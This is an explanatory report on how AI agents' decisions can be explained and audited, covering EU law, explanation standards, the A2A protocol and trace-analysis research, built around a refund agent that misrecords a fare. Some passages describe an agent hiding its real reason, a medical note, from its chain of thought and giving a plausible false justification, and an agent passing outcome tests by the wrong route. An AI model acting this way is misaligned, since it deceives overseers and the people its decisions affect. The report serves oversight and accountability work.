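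These accidents suggest a clause about whether a grader had access to the chain of thought. Such access is a fact about the training software, so an auditor with access to the developer's records could check it without deciding whether the chain of thought was true.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced an expansion of its chain-of-thought monitoring, which had focused on the training and internal use of its most advanced models. Constellation Research, in *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, reports that the company added a system that runs at every token (piece of text) the model generates and escalates concerns. This monitoring does little for the airline, which rents its model and may not be able to read the chain of thought. A requirement to keep the text readable would have to bind the model's developer, so it does not belong in a protocol for messages between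 agents.

### When the reason has to be the real one

All three proposals are strongest if what the agent says or writes reflects what causes its actions, but some checks don't depend on this. If the agent declares that the fare is basic and the booking lists it as "flex", the refusal is unjustified regardless of what happened inside the model. A supervisor can likewise refuse a suspicious payment because of its effect.

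The condition becomes essential when the agent has discretion. An agent that refused a passenger an exception because of her medical note could declare that her case "does not meet the grounds for an exception", with high confidence and no request for human judgment. The declared action would match the action taken, and the checkpoint message would accurately describe the effect. The note might appear only in the chain of thought, and the model could leave it out of there without much reasoning.

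## The view that people affected are owed an explanation

Many consumer advocates and lawyers think the rules should put the people affected first, and that anyone harmed by an automated decision should get an explanation that lets them understand and contest it. Auditors read an agent's records, and supervisors read its declarations and requests for approval, but the passenger who lost her refund usually sees none of these.

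They argue that a right to contest a decision is little use to someone who doesn't know what to contest. If the airline tells the passenger only that it has refused her refund, she can't tell whether to dispute the fare, the policy or the date of her request. A rejected job applicant may never learn that the employer's software misread a date on her CV. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of more than 40 European consumer groups, argues that people cannot detect errors or discrimination without an explanation. BEUC also expects that companies would hesitate to use criteria they might have to disclose. A business manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or sue.

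An engineer's log would not meet this need. The passenger might not understand it, and it would not cover what she could do next, such as asking for a person to review the decision.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right of this kind. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

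Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the EU Court of Justice confirmed that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite. An Austrian court ruled that the firm owed her more information, and a second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" had to include.

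The second court's expert had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether what it had told her was accurate.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual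 explanation. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the result behind the refusal, if that result differed from the one it sent CK.

An airline that answered the passenger's request with the agent's trace would therefore probably fail to comply, even if the trace were complete and signed. It is also harder to explain the principles "actually" applied when an agent made the decision. A credit score comes from a formula, so the company can look up the principles it applied. The airline has no comparable formula for how a language model reads a booking, and can be sure only of the policy, the tool results and whatever the agent wrote down.

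It is uncertain whether a refused refund is significant enough for Article 22. The Court applied the right to a contract worth €10 a month without questioning the contract's importance, which suggests that a fare of several hundred euros could qualify. Human involvement can also take a decision outside Article 22, which covers only solely automated decisions. Under European regulators' guidelines, a token review does not count as human involvement, so a supervisor who approves every denial without looking at it would probably not change the passenger's rights.

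The passenger could also use the ordinary right of access in Article 15, which lets people obtain their personal data and check that it is correct. The Court treated the credit profile generated by Dun & Bradstreet as data CK could request. By the same reasoning, the passenger could probably obtain the booking with "flex" and, if the airline had kept it, the agent's note with "basic".

Article 22(4) bars automated decisions based on health data, such as her medical note, unless the person has explicitly consented or the law permits them for a substantial public interest, in either case with safeguards. An agent that refused her an exception because of the note would probably break this rule, and a truthful list of the data used would reveal the breach. But the airline could write that list only if it knew the note had influenced the agent.

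Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, which the Court found incompatible with the GDPR.

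This procedure lets a judge examine an explanation without making the company's method public. But it is slow, and few passengers would go to court over a fare. The Court gave its judgment more than five years after the first Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and it only told the Austrian court how to interpret the law.

### The AI Act and financial supervision

The EU AI Act gives people affected by high-risk systems a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation using the system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the deployer cannot avoid the duty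 by having an employee make the final decision.

The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. Annex III includes recruitment and credit assessment, so the right could help job and loan applicants but probably not the airline passenger. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC concludes that where the GDPR right applies, Article 86 does not. A commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. It will probably be most useful for decisions in which a person plays a real part, as when a loan officer weighs an AI system's assessment against other evidence.

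Deployers often use systems that someone else built, so Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The provider's instructions must also describe, where applicable, the system's ability to supply information that helps explain the output. Article 13 gives the person affected no claim, but a deployer without that information would struggle to answer a request under Article 86.

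The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, postponed much of this, including Article 13. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes part of the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

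The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it seems unlikely that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

Some people may wait much longer, because the amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, generally exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that kept its old credit-scoring system unchanged might therefore never owe applicants an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

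Financial regulators often treat explanation as part of a firm's risk management rather than as an individual right. In 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. According to a bulletin on Mondaq, the toolkit includes explainability among the principles for using AI, and counts hard-to-interpret systems as a risk factor because firms may be unable to work out what caused an incident. IOSCO also warns that the complexity and opacity of agents make unwanted behaviour harder to detect. Supervisors may ask whether a firm is transparent enough with its key stakeholders. However, the toolkit is guidance for supervisors and gives clients no right to have a refusal explained.

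### Standards that call for explanations

None of these laws specifies how to test an explanation. NIST came closer in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312), a 2021 report. It is not a standard and sets no pass marks, but a standards body could turn its principles into clauses with tests such as these:

| Principle | What it asks for | Possible test on the refund agent |
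|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | Check that every denial comes with a reason |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients can understand the explanation | Ask a sample of passengers what the reason means |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output | Change the stated cause and see whether the decision changes |
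| Knowledge limits | The system operates only as designed and when sufficiently confident | Submit a booking with no fare type and see whether the agent declines to decide |

The refund agent could satisfy all four principles and still wrongly deny the refund. It gave a reason, the passenger could understand it, "basic" probably did cause the denial, and the agent registered no uncertainty about the fare. NIST distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, so a clause based on these principles would need a separate check of the facts. NIST's report does not address how to explain a run in which an early error causes a later action.

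IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several audiences, including users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, level 1 calls for documentation and level 2 for interactive training material. At level 3 the system can briefly explain its most recent activity on request, and at level 4 it can also answer questions about what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Level 5 calls for continuous explanation that adapts to the user. The standard does not set one level for every product, so a regulator or buyer would have to specify which level a product must meet.

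A tester can assess conformance by checking whether a product has the features for a given level, but a product with poor explanations could pass. The standard covers autonomous systems that act over time, including software, although its drafters did not have language-model agents in mind. At level 3, the airline's agent could explain its latest action, the denial, without tracing it to the mistaken note. Level 4 would serve the passenger better, because she could ask what the agent would do if she had a flex fare. A loan applicant who never interacts with the bank's agent would probably not count as a user, so the user levels would not help her.

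In 2025, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification that describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods might serve them at each stage of a system's life. It offers guidance but sets no minimum level of explanation, so a tester could do little more than check that the airline had identified its audiences and chosen suitable methods. It covers machine-learning models and AI systems in general and does not single out agents that act over several steps.

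### Explanation as an exchange of messages

A standard could also define how a person or program asks an agent for an explanation. Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues (2023), in *A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations*, describe such an exchange for agents that recommend things, such as restaurants or recipes. They also provide PyXMas, a Python library that implements it. The protocol has two roles, the explainer and the "explainee", and 13 types of message. The eight most relevant to the airline are below, with the denial treated as the agent's recommendation:

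| Message type | Sender | Use in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Passenger | Request a refund on a booking |
| Recommendation | Agent | Propose denying it |
| Why | Passenger | Ask for the grounds |
| Details | Agent | Supply an explanation |
| Unclear | Passenger | Ask for a better explanation |
| WhyNot | Passenger | Ask why the agent did not choose approval |
| Comparison | Agent | Compare denial with approval, if both are permissible |
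| Invalid | Agent | Explain why approval is not permissible |

The other five let the explainee accept or reject a recommendation, report a conflict with a personal preference, choose an alternative, or override the agent. Nearly every message includes the original query and the recommendation it concerns, so the recipient can understand it without referring to earlier ones.

The protocol shows that explanations can be part of ordinary traffic between agents and users. Some of its clauses would also be easy to test, for example by sending a WhyNot message and checking that a Comparison or Invalid message comes back about the right booking. But Ciatto and colleagues deliberately leave the content of explanations to developers, so both "the fare is basic" and "our system has assessed your request" would pass. A standard for decisions about people would also need to require fields such as the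 facts used, the rule applied and what would have changed the outcome.

Other parts of the protocol would need changing. A diner can override an agent's restaurant recommendation, but no airline would let passengers override a refund denial. The airline could replace the Override message with one that sends the case to an employee, which would also serve the right to human intervention under Article 22. In the protocol as published, the explainee can call an ordinary explanation unclear and ask for a better one, but the exchange ends after a single contrastive explanation. The passenger may need to follow up on contrastive explanations too.

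Ciatto and colleagues also disagree with BEUC about timing. They want agents to explain only on request, because unrequested explanations can be redundant and tiring. BEUC wants companies to explain every significant decision unprompted, which would help people who do not know they can ask. A short notice with each refusal, with more detail on request, would largely address both concerns.

### What the passenger would read

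For the refund, such a notice might read:

> We have refused your refund. An automated system made this decision using your fare type and our refund policy. It recorded your fare as basic, and basic fares are not refundable. We would have granted the refund if you had a flex fare. If your fare type is wrong, you can reply with your booking confirmation and an employee will review the decision.

The passenger has a confirmation that says "flex", so she can see that the agent relied on a wrong fact. She can point out the error without understanding language models, and the employee can verify it by opening the booking. If the airline had written only that her booking "does not meet the conditions of our refund policy", she would not have found the mistake. A standard should therefore require an explanation to state the specific value the agent relied on, here "basic", and not just the category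 "fare type".

The airline could use an ordinary program instead of the model to write this notice. The program would check each recorded fact against the booking system, then build the notice from those facts and the policy.

The notice works because the passenger knows what she bought and can spot a mistake. CK could not have noticed a wrong weight in Dun & Bradstreet's formula, and an applicant who reads "with a higher score, you would have received the loan" learns nothing she can check. The notice could also be incomplete, for example if it mentioned only the fare when the medical note had also influenced the agent. Even a good notice helps only people who read it and act on it, and user studies would be needed to find out how many do.

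### When several companies' agents contributed

Suppose instead that the airline's agent had refused the refund because another company's agent rated the request as likely fraud. In CK's case, the Court required an explanation from the company that supplied the score, not the phone company that refused the contract. That requirement builds on an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held there that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make or end a contract. The fraud-rating company would therefore probably have to explain its rating if the airline relied on it heavily. The airline might also have to explain how its own agent used the rating.

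If the airline's model supplier processes the passenger's data only on the airline's instructions, the GDPR normally leaves the duty to explain with the airline. Article 86 of the AI Act likewise puts the duty on the deployer, and IOSCO's toolkit holds financial firms responsible for their services whatever technology they use.

These rules identify who owes an explanation, but a person may still receive several partial explanations. In the flight-booking example, the airline could truthfully answer that it received a request for business class, and the user would still have to ask the agency why it sent one. A standard could instead require the company that announces a decision to explain the whole chain, and require the other agents to send it their main facts and grounds. Kühlewind and Birkholz's shared task identifier would help match these up. PyXMas has no role for a third party, but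 the airline's agent could act as the explainee in a second exchange with the fraud-rating agent.

The fraud-rating company might refuse to share the reasons for its rating with the airline, for instance because fraudsters could learn from them how to avoid detection. Under the Court's judgment, the company could not cite trade secrecy to withhold them from an authority or court, but the passenger would have to know where to send her request. So the airline's notice should at least name the company.

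## The view that protocols should leave explanation out

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is designed to let one agent give another a task without learning how the other carries it out. A fraud-rating company that kept its reasons from the airline would therefore break none of the protocol's rules. People who defend this design can still value explanation. They can leave it to laws, contracts and product tests, and object only to putting it in the messages that agents exchange.

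### Why A2A keeps agents opaque to each other

Google published the A2A protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles, which means that agents collaborate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". A later version keeps this wording.

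The project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide on the foundation's website, explains that an agent that delegates a task gets a card describing what the other agent offers, an identifier for the task, the states the task passes through, and the result, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

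Reddy and colleagues repeat the principle in the May version of their IETF draft, for agents that divide a problem among themselves: "Each agent remains opaque to others, collaborating only through the protocol interface." They also describe agents that share their reasoning when several of them study the same question and try to reach a consensus. These agents exchange intermediate conclusions because that is their task.

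The case for opacity is mostly practical. An agent might be a language model or an old pricing program behind a new interface, and a mandatory field for reasons would have to suit both. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* adds that opacity helps protect private data and intellectual property.

Changing a protocol also disrupts the software that uses it. Version 1.0 of A2A broke software that read messages in the previous version, and according to Ghumare, the JavaScript toolkit didn't support the new version until four months later. Researchers still disagree about what a good explanation of an agent's action looks like, so a format set now would probably need changing later, with the same disruption.

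An agent can be opaque to other agents without being opaque to an auditor. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* calls opacity a key principle, but also advises both sides to keep detailed logs with task identifiers and audit trails for significant events. An auditor could read both companies' logs even though neither agent can see inside the other. Most of this is advice, so a company could probably follow the protocol and keep very little. Interoperability is a good reason to leave explanations out of the messages, but not to keep no records.

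### Testing what the agent does

A2A's test tools suggest what a protocol standard can enforce. Ghumare describes an inspector that displays an agent's raw messages beside a validation report, and a testing kit that the project runs on its own implementations. Version 1.0 requires any stream of updates about a task to start with the task, and tools like these can check that it does, but they cannot check whether an explanation is true.

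A2A already lets agents give one kind of explanation. An agent that needs a credential or a person's approval can put its task into an "authorization required" state and explain why in the status message. A tester can confirm that the message contains text, but the text could be the same for every request.

If a standard made such explanations mandatory, companies would have an incentive to write boilerplate, because a vague reason passes the same test as a specific one with less risk of being wrong. Dun & Bradstreet's vague answer to CK suggests that this danger is real, since the company had a legal duty to explain.

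*Can AI Explain Itself?*, the Wiley note on NIST's 2020 draft principles, makes the related objection that parts of the draft fell outside typical technical standard-setting because they dealt with how people understand explanations. Wiley also wrote that NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks succeeded because they avoided value-based policy judgments.

A standard could instead test the agent's decisions and limit its permissions. For the refund agent, the clauses might be:

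- The agent makes no wrongful denials on 3,000 past requests for which staff have established the right answer.
- The software around the agent blocks any denial when the booking system lists a flex fare.
- The agent cannot open medical notes when handling ordinary refunds.

The number 3,000 comes from a simple calculation. If an agent wrongly denies a proportion p of requests, its chance of getting through n independent requests without a wrongful denial is

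(1 − p)^n

An agent that wrongly denies one request in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a wrongful denial. A test of that size with no wrongful denials is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower, provided that the test requests resemble those the agent will receive in use. Two laboratories using the same requests and pass mark should usually agree on the result, but no one can promise such agreement for a clause that requires an agent to give its true reasons.

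An agent can pass outcome tests even if it reaches the right result in the wrong way. Suppose the refund agent never reads the fare and writes "basic" because the refund policy mentions basic fares. If all 3,000 test requests concern basic fares, it will get a perfect score. Adding flex fares would expose the fault, but somebody has to think of adding them. A trace of a single run might show that the agent wrote down a fare before looking at the booking.

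Testers can sometimes tell from decisions alone that an agent is deciding for the wrong reasons. For example, they can submit the same request many times with and without a medical note and compare the refusal rates. A clear difference would mean the note influenced the agent, whatever reasons it gave. This works well for factors testers already suspect, such as health or ethnicity, but is much less useful for an influence nobody has thought of.

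### Whether a good track record is enough

Two philosophers have defended relying on systems that nobody can explain. Alex John London argued in 2019 that people expect explanations from experts because experts in fields such as structural engineering understand the causes well enough to give reliable ones. Medicine often lacks that understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and London noted that it was still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

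Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better reason for trust than an explanation. In such cases, choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths.

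London applies this to a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Critics cite the case as proof that people need to be able to see how a model works. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. Using it to decide who needs intensive care would be a mistake, because that is a different task and needs its own test. He would limit each system to its validated uses, compare it with existing practice in trials, and keep checking it afterwards.

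Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified confidence in a result or protection against discrimination. If there is another way to get those things, a system may not need to be interpretable. One such way is to compare refusal rates with and without a medical note.

London's argument fits the fraud rating better than the refund denial. A fraud rating is based on patterns in past data, often with no settled theory of why they hold. The airline wrote its own refund policy, so a denial should follow from a known rule and a fact about the booking. The refund case is therefore closer to the engineer's bridge than to the doctor's lithium, and London accepts that explanations can support trust where people understand the domain well.

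Agents are also hard to validate in the way he requires, because they choose their own steps and a change to the policy text, a tool or the rented model can make earlier test results unreliable. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in medical AI a problem when it undermines generalisability or the joint decisions of clinicians and machines. The same problems could arise when the refund agent handles a new type of fare, or when a supervisor has to approve its denial.

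The need for explanation also depends on how much the system does alone. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. The refund agent acts autonomously, although its mistakes are much less serious than a wrong diagnosis.

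The harder problem for London and Krishnan is the person who wants to contest one decision. If the agent is right 99.5% of the time, it will still make 50 mistakes in 10,000 requests. The passenger can't tell from the accuracy figure whether hers is one of the 50, and the figure could make an employee less willing to believe her. She could get her refund without an explanation if an employee reviewed the booking afresh. But she would need a reason to think a review was worth requesting, and the airline would need to offer reviews to everybody.

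### Explaining small decisions

In its note, Wiley objects to explanations of low-risk decisions and also warns that readers could interpret NIST's draft as requiring many different kinds of explanation, which would overburden developers. Wiley advises companies on AI regulation, so it has reason to favour light requirements, but its objection about low-risk decisions is stronger for agents than it was for the systems of 2020. The refund run has six steps, so an airline handling 10,000 such requests a day would have 60,000 steps to explain, including every routine booking lookup.

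A protocol is a poor place to require more explanation when more is at stake. An agent that receives a request for a fare type can't tell whether its answer will decide a refund of €40 or €4,000. The stakes can also become clear only later, as with the refund agent's note, which looked trivial when the agent wrote it. A sensible rule would be to keep a basic record of every step and require an explanation only for significant decisions. EU law already limits its rights to explanation in a similar way, to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

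### A compromise: an identifier in the message, records elsewhere

If agents shouldn't have to explain themselves to each other, but auditors and passengers sometimes need explanations, the protocol can carry only an identifier. Each company then keeps its own records under that identifier, and laws or contracts determine who may read them.

Much of the technology exists. A2A gives every task an identifier, and Google recommends that agents also pass tracing identifiers in the headers of their messages. Aion documents a similar optional A2A extension, in which the calling agent sends tracing information with its request. The receiving agent's operator can use that information to link its own logs but doesn't have to send it back.

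*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional extension that makes the responding agent return a list of the tools and agents it called. If one of those agents also supports the extension, its list can appear inside the first, giving the caller a single view of the whole task. The list also reveals which tools another company uses, so companies that chose A2A for its opacity may refuse to turn the extension on.

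An airline that calls another company's fare agent shows how the division would work. Rosenberg and Jennings (2025), in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, an IETF draft that expired in November 2025, describe a "sidebar", in which one agent consults another and the user sees none of the exchange. Suppose a partner airline sold the passenger's ticket, so the refund agent consults the partner's fare agent in a sidebar:

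1. The refund agent asks for the fare type and attaches a new random identifier, shortened here to 7f3a.
2. The fare agent looks up the ticket and finds "flex".
3. It makes a mistake and answers "basic".
4. The refund agent applies the policy and denies the refund.

Each company now has part of the story:

| Company | Its record under 7f3a |
|---|---|
| Airline | Question sent; answer "basic" received; policy lookup; denial |
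| Partner | Question received; ticket lookup "flex"; answer "basic" sent |

The airline's record shows no mistake, because its agent applied the policy correctly to the answer it received. An auditor who can read both records will find the contradiction in the partner's record. The identifier saves the auditor from matching thousands of entries by time and booking number, and neither agent has to reveal its reasoning or tools to the other.

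The contract between the airlines could let an auditor read the partner's record whenever a passenger disputes a decision. Data protection law could entitle the passenger to her own data from both companies. Knowing the identifier should not be enough to open the records, and Ghumare notes that the same rule applies to A2A's task identifiers. Reddy and colleagues warn that persistent identifiers make it possible to track an agent's activity, which is a good reason to use a new random number for each task.

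An identifier is useful only if each company keeps records under it. A conformance test can confirm that the fare agent received 7f3a and passed it to the next system, but the partner might have logged nothing under it or deleted the log after a week. The contract or the law therefore has to specify what each company records and how long it keeps those records. Gaps can also occur inside a company. Ghumare reports that builders complain about requests that cross from A2A into MCP tools, because separate software monitors each layer. If the identifier isn't passed on at that point, the auditor may be unable to connect the fare agent's answer to the ticket lookup.

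The two companies may also have no contract, because A2A lets an agent find and use another that its operator has never dealt with. Extensions partly solve this, since an agent can declare on its card which ones it supports, and callers can insist on them. The airline could tell its agent to use only fare agents that promise to keep records and open them to an auditor. But the card would contain only a promise from an unfamiliar company, and the passenger would be better protected if the law required those records.

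## Can a multi-step action be explained from its trace?

Even if the law required companies to keep complete records of what their agents do, someone would still have to turn those records into explanations. This is easy for the refund agent, because a person can read its six steps in a minute and spot the mistaken note. Many agents run for much longer, so researchers are trying to automate the work. Their tools can find many steps that break a known rule, but are less reliable at identifying which step caused a failure. Confirming a cause usually means running the agent again with that step changed.

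### Why the final answer is not enough

A refund agent told a passenger that her fare was not refundable, the same reply it would have given someone with a basic fare. Anyone who reads only the request and the reply can't tell these cases apart. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much the intermediate steps help, using a simulated support desk that handles refunds. Mohammadi scripted correct runs and inserted a single fault, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, into copies of them. Language models then judged 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

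Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. When a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, was given only the request and the reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching fault-free runs equally often, so it had not detected the faults. When given every step and instructions to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 fault-free runs. It also identified the right step for every fault it caught, except where the agent had stopped too early.

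The model was poor at checking the agent's statements against tool results. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply, and the model caught only 9. It passed one reply with a false statement that a subscription had been cancelled, although no tool result mentioned a subscription. A checker would similarly have to compare the note with the booking to catch the refund agent's error.

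Inserted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk for 60 cases. A rule checker found faults in 13 of them, and the judging model flagged 6 of those 13. A smaller model flagged 397 of the original 400 runs, including every clean one. It would have scored 99% on a test with only faulty runs, so a conformance test for such tools needs clean runs too.

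### Checking runs against general rules

Chaduvula and colleagues argue more broadly that attribution, which scores how much each input contributed, works for single predictions but cannot reliably diagnose an agent's failures, while checks on the trace can.

One test of attribution on single predictions used programs that sort job adverts into IT and non-IT. It measured whether attribution still ranked the same words as most influential after slight changes to the adverts. The correlation between rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

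The agent experiments used 50 customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench Airline benchmark and 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 checked each trace against six general rules, without being told whether the run had succeeded. One rule required the agent to keep a consistent account of the facts, which the refund agent failed to do when it read "flex" and noted "basic". GPT-5 found violations of this rule in 52.6% of failed airline runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Airline runs that violated the rule succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs that followed it.

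These figures suggest that losing track of facts is a common way for agents to fail. The figures are weak evidence against attribution, because Chaduvula and colleagues never applied it to what the agents had read. They reduced each airline run to GPT-5's six yes-or-no labels, trained a simple model to predict success from those labels, and used SHAP to score the labels. The scores could not identify a faulty step, because the labels contained no information about steps. The experiment does not show whether attribution could have traced the refund denial to the note.

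The evidence for the trace checks has problems too:

- Chaduvula and colleagues do not report comparing GPT-5's labels with human ones, and they acknowledge that an automated judge introduces subjectivity.
- The published percentages for the airline runs imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the results table lists 28 and 22. If three runs are simply in the wrong column, the gap on consistent facts would still be at least 45% to 21%.
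- Two successes in 33 AssistantBench tasks is 6%, not the reported 17.39%. A scoring rule that gives partial credit could explain the difference, but the paper does not mention one. Two successes are in any case too few to show what separates good runs from bad ones.
- By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on consistent facts in about 3% of comparisons, and the researchers compared six rules.

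A violation is also not necessarily the cause of a failure. Based on the published percentages, 6 successful airline runs broke the rule on consistent facts and 9 failed runs did not. Successful runs also broke the rule on correct tool use more often than failed runs did. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supports conclusions about correlation.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example of how correlations can mislead. In one safety benchmark, 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through the responses of online services. But 84.6% of the tasks Pakhomov and Nijkamp labelled delivered the attack that way, so the first figure may reflect only the benchmark's design, not a tendency of agents to trust these responses too readily.

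### Building an explanation from cited evidence

A list of broken rules would mean little to the passenger. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, describe a way to produce an account that ordinary users can read and auditors can check. It has six stages:

1. Split the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately.
2. At each step, infer from the agent's next action whether it is treating each requirement as settled.
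3. Look for evidence that settles the requirement, separately in the agent's own text (internal) and in tool results (external).
4. Discard any finding that does not cite a suitable entry in the trace.
5. Compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and label any mismatch.
6. Write the explanation from the resulting report alone, without going back to the trace.

A language model splits the goal, reads the steps and writes the explanation, while ordinary code assigns the labels. The labels name four kinds of mismatch. "Ungrounded" means that the agent acted as if a requirement were settled when nothing in the trace settled it. The other three mean that the agent failed to act on internal evidence, external evidence or both.

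The refund run shows how much depends on the wording of the requirements. Just before the denial, three possible wordings would probably receive these labels:

| Requirement | Agent treats it as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out the fare type | Yes | Yes ("basic") | Yes ("flex") | Fully grounded |
| Establish that the fare is basic | Yes | Yes ("basic") | No | Self-grounded |
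| Establish that the fare is flex | No | No | Yes ("flex") | Missed external evidence |

Only "missed external evidence" counts as a mismatch. In the experiments, the model wrote the requirements from the user's request before analysing the run, so it would probably have chosen something like "find out the fare type". The trace contains two different fare types, but the label would still be "fully grounded". The report would cite both entries, so an auditor who followed the citations would find the contradiction. A standard that relied on these labels would need a separate check that the cited values match. Vineis and colleagues do not claim to judge whether an agent's final answer is correct.

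The method generated reports and explanations for 548 traces of agents answering questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and HotpotQA. A human annotator wrote reference reports for 32 of the traces. On average, the method's reports matched the reference on 81.6% of the requirements. The same language model scored 6.1% when it filled in the whole report from a single prompt. One wrong detail made the whole entry for a requirement wrong at that step, so the low score does not mean that the model misunderstood 94% of what happened.

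The written explanations allow a fairer comparison. Human raters judged 46% of the explanations from direct prompting to be unfaithful to the trace. Overall, they rated 31% of the explanations from direct prompting positively, compared with 97% of those from the full method. Both sets were generated with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and a stronger model might narrow the gap.

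Vineis and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the human raters. The model caught 11 of the 33 explanations that people rated poor overall. It did better when it compared explanations with the method's structured report, catching 14 of the 16 that people had judged unfaithful to the trace. A test laboratory should therefore give the model a verified reference to compare each explanation with, rather than simply ask it whether the explanation is good.

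The 32 annotated traces came from only 12 questions, and all the agents answered questions rather than changing bookings or moving money. The method also cannot recover anything the operator did not log. If the airline had not logged the agent's note, "establish that the fare is basic" would change from "self-grounded" to "ungrounded". The explanation would then imply that the agent had no basis for the denial, when it had a false one.

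### Finding the step that went wrong

An engineer who has to repair an agent needs to know which step to fix. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 traces in which human experts had marked 841 errors. Language models had to identify the type and location of each error, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested three automated methods for finding the cause of failures in logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for naming the step that caused the failure. Naming the agent could still help in cases like the flight booking, where the user mainly needs to know which company to pursue.

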